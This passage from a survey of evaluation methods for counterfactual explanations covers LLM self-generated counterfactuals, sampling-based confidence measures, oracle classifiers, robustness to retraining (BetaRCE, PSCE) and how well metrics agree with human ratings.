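A model can get a high flip rate by making huge edits. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They described people, houses and patients using two to four features, such as age and education, and asked seven models for a binary prediction, for example whether a person earns more than $50,000. Each task had at most 1,936 possible descriptions, so they could run each model on all of them and find the nearest true counterfactual for each one.

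They then asked each model for a counterfactual in two ways. One prompt asked only for a description that would change the model's answer. The other asked for the smallest such change and explained how to measure distance. The table gives validity averaged over the seven models, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

| Task | Any change | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% (89–100%) | 36% (10–67%) |
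| House price | 96% (78–100%) | 20% (10–40%) |
| Heart disease | 98% (91–100%) | 27% (19–34%) |

With the first prompt, the models changed the inputs more than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to edit a house so that it would be worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, in 46% of cases. Such a house is obviously expensive, so the counterfactual reveals almost nothing about where o3's prediction changes.

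With the second prompt, the edits were mostly too small. If a model's estimates of its own decision boundary erred equally in both directions, about half the edits would cross it, and the averages are well below half. The successful edits ended very close to the boundary, but they are a selected group, because a tiny edit works only on inputs that were already near it.

Mayne and colleagues found that unstable predictions explain little of the failure. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. Arithmetic is not the main problem either, because the reasoning models picked the nearest of four candidates 98% to 100% of the time. In the 30 reasoning transcripts they read, DeepSeek-R1 70B never tried to predict its own answer to the edited description, and treated the decision boundary as belonging to some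 other model. Telling it to predict its own answers raised validity on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. The contrast between the two prompts is still a good reason to report the distance next to any flip rate for self-explanations.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test in which an observer predicts the model's answer to a nearby question, once with the model's explanation and once without it. A good explanation improves the predictions, and the test doesn't depend on a flip. The enormous house would be a poor explanation by this test, because knowing that it costs more than $1.5 million hardly helps the observer predict the model's answer for a house with one more bedroom.

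### Graded measures for sampled answers

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each possible next token has a probability. When the answer is a single label word, these probabilities give a target confidence directly:

P("positive") / [P("positive") + P("negative")]

The probability of a label with several tokens is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. This works less well when the model reasons before it answers, because the label's probability then depends on the reasoning it sampled. Some commercial services also don't provide token probabilities.

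Repeated sampling works in every case. The researcher asks the same question n times and calculates the fraction of answers that match the target. This requires n times as many queries, but a single sampled answer can be badly misleading. Suppose a model answers "approve" 30% of the time and "refuse" 70% of the time, and the edit has no effect on it. If the researcher samples one answer before the edit and one after, the two will differ with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, so the untargeted flip rate would be 42% even though the edit does nothing.

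Most researchers avoid sampling noise by setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always takes the most probable next token. This applies the highest-score rule to each token, but it hides whether "refuse" won by 51 to 49 or by 99 to 1. Kalyvas et al. report only such all-or-nothing flips. Dehghanighobadi et al. and Mayne et al. repeated their experiments at higher temperatures and found broadly similar validity, but they still counted flips. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a single run is not enough to judge whether a self-explanation is faithful, because the same model can give different answers to the same input.

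Some methods use graded measures to produce counterfactuals but report plain flip rates. iFlip can pass the explained model's confidence to the model that writes the counterfactual, and Song and colleagues choose which words to replace by how far the predicted probabilities move. Zheng and Pamuksuz's SCENE, which scores soft counterfactuals, is an exception, but it applies to classifiers rather than to sampled answers. For language models, Mayne and colleagues come closest to a graded measure. They plot the share of 50 rewordings for which Llama 3.3 70B predicted an income above $50,000, for each combination of age and education. The share was near 0 or 1 almost everywhere and intermediate only in a narrow band around the boundary.

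*Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses repeated sampling to measure how often a language model shows a given behaviour. It takes 30 responses per measurement for evaluation and 10 for the data on which it trains models to predict their own answers to counterfactual questions. With samples this small, only large shifts in probability would be visible for a single counterfactual. If half of the answers match the target, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 33% to 67% with 30 responses and from 24% to 76% with 10.

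## What a changed prediction does not establish

The validity measures described so far use only the explained model's output. They can show that the output changed as required, but not whether the changed input belongs to its new class. The mismatch between the two is greatest for images. An attacker can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier puts it in a different class. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example.

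Wachter and colleagues noted in 2017 that counterfactual explanations resemble adversarial examples. DeepFool, an adversarial attack, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its class, and they call the result "a counterfactual by a different name". They saw two differences. Attacks usually change many variables slightly, whereas a good explanation changes few. Attacks also seem to produce images just outside the space of real ones, while a counterfactual should describe a possible world. Wachter and colleagues therefore wanted more research before anyone relied on counterfactuals to explain image classifiers. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, later worked out conditions under which popular methods of the two kinds are equivalent.

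Adversarial images can also score well on graded measures. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that an imperceptible change can make a network misclassify an image "entirely and confidently". According to *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), an expanded version of the review by Verma and colleagues, attackers often aim far beyond the decision boundary. An adversarial image can therefore have a target confidence of 0.99, a wide class margin and a probability loss of zero. COUT is a partial exception, since the attack that Khorram and Li tested scored at most half as high on it as their own method did.

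The same search can find both counterfactuals and adversarial examples, but Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes them mainly by the true label. An adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. A classifier that is always right therefore still has counterfactuals, such as a 9 that closely resembles a given 3, but it has no adversarial examples.

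A measure computed only from the explained model's output therefore cannot distinguish a real 9 from a 3 that the model mistakes for a 9. Telling them apart requires a person or a second model.

Freiesleben also explains why the problem is worse for images than for loan applications. The training images cover a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations, and images of different classes lie far apart. The nearest input with a different prediction is therefore likely to lie where there was no training data and the model is unreliable. Tables have fewer features and simpler relations between them, but the problem can still occur. In one of Freiesleben's examples, a loan applicant gets approval by reporting two more pets than she has.

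### Checking with an oracle classifier

*On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent, 2021) shows how easily tiny changes can get good scores. It compares two counterfactuals for a handwritten 7, both with 9 as the target. On one distance measure, the counterfactual that still looks like a 7 scores about ten times better than the one that looks like a 9, because it changes the image less.

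Their remedy is the oracle score. They train a second model, the oracle classifier, and count how often it and the explained model put a counterfactual in the same class, using only counterfactuals that changed the explained model's prediction. The table shows the results for CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs, where the change was between makeup and no makeup. The third column is the product of the first two.

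| Method | Validity rate | Oracle score among valid counterfactuals | Valid and confirmed by the oracle | Average change to the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | 96% | 83% | 80% | 147 |
| Van Looveren and Klaise's method | 81% | 33% | 27% | 344 |
| Generative method | 99% | 90% | 89% | 684 |

Van Looveren and Klaise's method changed the prediction for four in five faces, but the oracle agreed with the change for only about one in four. Hvilshøj and colleagues' own generative method did best on both measures and made the largest changes. It explains its own network, while the other two methods explain a different one, so the difference in networks may account for some of the gap.

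The oracle score can depend heavily on the oracle. In an experiment on MNIST, Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the pixel values, retrained the models that compute the measures, and scored the same counterfactuals again. The score of Wachter's method fell from 73% to 48%, while the scores of the other two methods moved by about one point. A newly trained oracle can evidently classify a counterfactual differently when the changes are subtle. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that the score may reflect the oracle more than the explained model, and that an attack might fool both.

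For data in which every item has several labels, they propose the Label Variation Score. It uses one oracle o_l for each label l, such as makeup, lipstick or smiling:

LVS_l = (1/N) Σ_i JS[ o_l(x_i), o_l(x′_i) ]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. If a counterfactual removes makeup, the score for makeup should be high, the score for lipstick may be high too, and the score for smiling should stay low.

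One test of this used FakeMNIST, a dataset with a known right answer. Its images show digits, but the labels are assigned at random and encoded only in a few coloured pixels in the top-left corner. The generative method scored high for its effect on the corner label and zero for its effect on the digit. The other two methods had less effect on the corner label and also altered the irrelevant digits.

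### Robust and ordinary classifiers

A plain agreement rate between an oracle and the explained model counts an image as a success even when both still put it in its original class, unless such images are removed first. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* therefore replaces the oracle score with oracle target accuracy, the share of generated images that the oracle puts in the target class. It uses several oracles because any one of them may be wrong.

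The experiment uses the same ImageNet photographs and classifiers as the earlier comparison of targets, with the ideal target for each photograph. Madry is the only robust classifier, meaning small adversarial changes seldom fool it. The ranges run from the strictest oracle to the most lenient.

| Explained classifier | Target accuracy | Oracle target accuracy | Target accuracy, no cone projection | Oracle target accuracy, no cone projection |
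|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 0.84 | 0.66–0.76 | 0.84 | 0.65–0.76 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 | 0.32–0.43 | 0.98 | 0.03–0.10 |
| UnetE | 0.99 | 0.36–0.57 | 0.95 | 0.05–0.30 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.95 | 0.28–0.54 | 0.83 | 0.01–0.20 |
| SwinTFL | 0.90 | 0.30–0.64 | 0.71 | 0.01–0.28 |
| SIMCLR | 0.45 | 0.07–0.20 | 0.57 | 0.01–0.03 |
| Random weights | 0.00 | 0.14–0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.04 |

Madry has a lower target accuracy than four of the other classifiers, but the oracles classify its counterfactuals as the target class far more often. AlexNet classifies 99% of its counterfactuals as the target class, but no oracle classifies more than 43% of them that way.

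Even these figures are too favorable to the ordinary classifiers, as the last two columns show. Gradients from non-robust classifiers are noisy, so the method normally uses Madry's gradient and adjusts it to point within 30 degrees of the explained classifier's own, a step called cone projection. Without this step, the oracles assign at most 10% of AlexNet's images to the target class, while AlexNet assigns 98% of them to it.

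The network with random weights classified none of the images as the target class, so none is a valid counterfactual, but the oracles assigned 14% to 23% of them to that class. Madry's gradients had produced the change, and the explained network contributed nothing useful. A method can therefore raise its oracle target accuracy by using what another model has learned about the target class, which makes its images more convincing but less informative about the model it is meant to explain.

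### When the second model disagrees

One objection to using oracle scores at all is that a counterfactual explanation should show what the explained model does, so it is unclear why another model's prediction should matter. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* makes this argument about its own results, attributing low oracle scores to classifiers that rely on features with little bearing on the class rather than to a fault in the method. ConvNeXt classifies 88% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but users should trust it less after seeing how little it takes to change its prediction.

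The objection holds for biased models. The law-school counterfactuals changed black students' race to white and raised their earlier grades and entrance exam scores. A second network that ignored race would have responded only to the grades and scores, so its prediction might have stayed below average. An oracle test could then have discarded the most important finding, that the first network used race. The Label Variation Score has a similar ambiguity. If removing makeup also changes the score for smiling, the method may have altered something irrelevant, or the explained model may use smiles to detect makeup.

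Some prediction changes reveal very little about the model. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that a search for counterfactuals can exploit small local irregularities in a classifier that don't reflect its general behavior. For example, if a smile classifier gives different predictions for two faces that look identical, a viewer learns that the classifier is fragile but not which features it uses to detect a smile.

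Bender and colleagues use a second model that should share the patterns the explained model has learned, including the flawed ones. They create it by distillation, training a new network from different random weights to imitate the explained model's outputs. If the explained model judges tissue samples by the hospital they came from, the copy should too, but it should not share effects that depend on the original's particular weights. Among counterfactuals that change the explained model's prediction, their non-adversarial rate is the share that also change the copy's prediction.

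The next table gives the flip rate first and the non-adversarial rate second, both in per cent. For the third column, Bender and colleagues added a copyright tag that tends to appear with smiles, so that the model could learn the wrong cue. In the tissue images, tissue type is similarly correlated with the hospital.

| Method | Smile | Blond hair | Smile, with tag | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
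| ACE | 99.0, 98.0 | 51.0, 80.4 | 34.0, 55.9 | 56.5, 29.2 |
| DiME | 100.0, 91.0 | 92.0, 64.1 | 88.5, 12.4 | 93.0, 44.6 |
| FastDiME | 100.0, 78.0 | 75.0, 52.3 | 57.5, 14.8 | 77.5, 60.0 |
| SCE | 81.0, 92.6 | 91.0, 97.8 | 94.0, 100.0 | 53.0, 100.0 |

On the plain smile task, most flips also work on the copy. With the tag, DiME flips the explained model's prediction in 88.5% of attempts, but only one in eight of those flips also works on the copy, so both predictions flip in 11% of attempts.

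SCE, the method of Bender and colleagues, has an advantage here because it searches with a smoothed network that they also distil from the explained model, so its search resembles the test. Their other experiment is better evidence that the non-adversarial rate measures something useful. They simulated a user who knows the right answers and uses the counterfactuals to correct the training data. They then retrained the model and measured what share of its errors had disappeared.

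DiME had the highest flip rate on both the tissue images and the smile data with the tag, but it was the least useful method for repairing the model. On the tissue images, DiME flipped 93% of predictions, and the model made slightly more errors after the corrections (a gain of −3.8%). SCE flipped only 53%, but its counterfactuals removed 22% of the errors. With a vision transformer trained on the smile data, DiME flipped 90% and left the errors almost unchanged (−0.4%), while SCE flipped 66.5% and removed 30.9% of them.

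### Validity after retraining

The distilled copy differs from the explained model mainly in its training run. A lender's next model may also be trained on new data or have a new design. An applicant may need a year to save the money the counterfactual requires, and by then the lender may have retrained its model, so the same change may no longer lead to approval.

Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on Their Robustness to Model Change*, turn this into a probability. The user first specifies which kinds of retraining to expect, such as a new random seed. A counterfactual x′ for the model M is δ-robust if

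P( M′(x′) = M(x′) ) ≥ δ

where M′ is a model drawn at random from those that such retraining could produce. It is like a validity rate, except that the average runs over models instead of inputs. A δ of 0.9 means that up to one in ten retrained models might still turn the applicant down.

Nobody can train every possible model, so Stępka and colleagues estimate the probability from k of them:

1. Retrain the model k times and count how many of the new models, a, still give x′ the desired class.
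2. Describe the uncertainty about the true probability with a Beta distribution with parameters a + 0.5 and k − a + 0.5.
3. Accept x′ if the distribution puts at least a chosen share α of its weight above δ.

The main comparison in the BetaRCE paper uses 32 models and α = 0.95. If all 32 agree, the lower limit is about 0.94, so the counterfactual passes at δ = 0.9. If one disagrees, the limit falls to about 0.88 and the counterfactual fails. At δ = 0.8, it passes with two disagreeing models but fails with three. When a counterfactual fails, BetaRCE searches outwards from it for the nearest input that passes. The lender can use the same 32 models for every applicant, so it has to train them only once.

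The next table shows how often counterfactuals for a neural network kept their class after retraining, for a diabetes dataset and for HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset. "New sample" means that the model was retrained on a random resample of the original data.

| Method | Diabetes, new architecture | Diabetes, new sample | Diabetes, new seed | HELOC, new architecture | HELOC, new sample | HELOC, new seed |
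|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 92% | 89% | 92% | 91% | 78% | 82% |
| Growing Spheres | 94% | 85% | 85% | 86% | 79% | 75% |
| FACE | 87% | 69% | 72% | 83% | 72% | 72% |
| BetaRCE, δ = 0.9 | 98% | 94% | 90% | 94% | 88% | 90% |

Changing only the random seed invalidated 8% to 28% of the ordinary counterfactuals. FACE, which looks for counterfactuals in regions with plenty of real data, did worst in every column, so plausible counterfactuals do not necessarily stay valid when the model changes.

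BetaRCE started from the Growing Spheres counterfactuals and improved them in all six columns, but it reached only 88% on HELOC with a new sample, instead of the guaranteed 90%. The distance from the original application also rose there from 2.8 to 4.5, so an applicant would have to make a larger change for a better chance that it will still count. The guarantee covers only the kinds of retraining that the user anticipated. When Stępka and colleagues tested BetaRCE on a different kind, the share of surviving counterfactuals sometimes fell by up to four points.

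*Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* tries to predict durability from the current model's confidence. It uses a Bayesian classifier, which keeps a probability distribution over its possible weights instead of a single set. The method, PSCE, looks for a counterfactual whose target confidence, averaged over that distribution, is at least 1 − δ, and whose confidence varies little from one set of weights to another. (Here δ is the permitted shortfall from certainty, so a small δ is the strict choice.) After an update, the new target confidence is at least

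(1 − δ) − 2√(D/2)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions over weights, a measure of how far the update moved them. Suppose δ = 0.05 and the counterfactual should keep a confidence above 0.5, which guarantees its class. Then 2√(D/2) can be at most 0.45, so D can be at most about 0.101.

The limit is stricter than necessary because the proof multiplies the difference between the two distributions by two, which isn't needed for a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1. Without that factor, D could be as large as 0.405.

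It is harder to know how large D is when a lender retrains. In the main test, the researchers trained a network on 95% of a breast-cancer dataset, then added 1% of the data at a time and adjusted only the last layer, with a very small learning rate. D never exceeded 0.0005, about 1/200 of the limit, and the counterfactual's confidence stayed above 0.997. The formula held, but such a small update would hardly threaten any confident counterfactual. The paper notes that the bound is meaningful only for small learning rates, so it does not cover the complete retraining that Stępka and colleagues studied.

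The guarantee also applies only to counterfactuals that meet the confidence condition. On the breast-cancer data, only 86.8% of PSCE's counterfactuals with this kind of network reached the desired class. The comparison included every output, whether or not it met the condition.

### Agreement with human ratings

Researchers agree on validity more than on any other measure of counterfactuals. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds no clear guidelines for using any other single measure. This agreement does not show whether people prefer the counterfactuals that score well, and the best recent study can answer only part of that question.

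Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people recruited online rate 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease, all generated with Van Looveren and Klaise's method. Participants rated whether the prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Each counterfactual received about 24 sets of ratings. Liedeker and colleagues averaged the five ratings and compared the result with seven automated measures.

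Validity was not one of the seven, and it could not have predicted the ratings because it was the same for every item. Liedeker and colleagues drew their sample only from the cases where the method had succeeded. It had failed on more than half of the mushroom and heart-disease cases and on half of the obesity cases. The participants also had no access to the model, so they could not have noticed an invalid counterfactual unless someone told them.

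The study included target confidence only as part of another measure, a version of the oracle score that multiplies the explained model's target confidence by that of a second model. This score's correlation with the ratings was below 0.1 in either direction. That is weak evidence against target confidence itself, because the product can't separate the two models' contributions. Confidence also had little room to vary in the sample, since every counterfactual on the two-class datasets had already passed 0.5.

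The trust score was the only measure that correlated significantly with the average rating across all 85 items. It compares a counterfactual's distance to real examples of its own class with its distance to examples of the nearest other class. The correlation was 0.31, so the trust score accounts for just under 10% of the variation in ratings. The direction of the correlation is uncertain because participants answered on a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no", but Liedeker and colleagues interpret higher numbers as better without saying whether they reversed the scale. If they didn't, people tended to give worse ratings to counterfactuals with higher trust scores.

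The pattern also changed with the dataset. For mushrooms, the number and size of the changes correlated with several of the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, the strongest correlations were with other measures, and for heart disease no correlation was significant. With 25 to 30 items per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, so it may have missed weaker ones.

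Combining the measures didn't help much. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations of the seven measures with five kinds of prediction model. On average, every kind they report did worse than guessing the mean rating. The best model of satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, a random forest using three measures, explained 33% of the variation, but it was selected from 127 attempts on 25 explanations.
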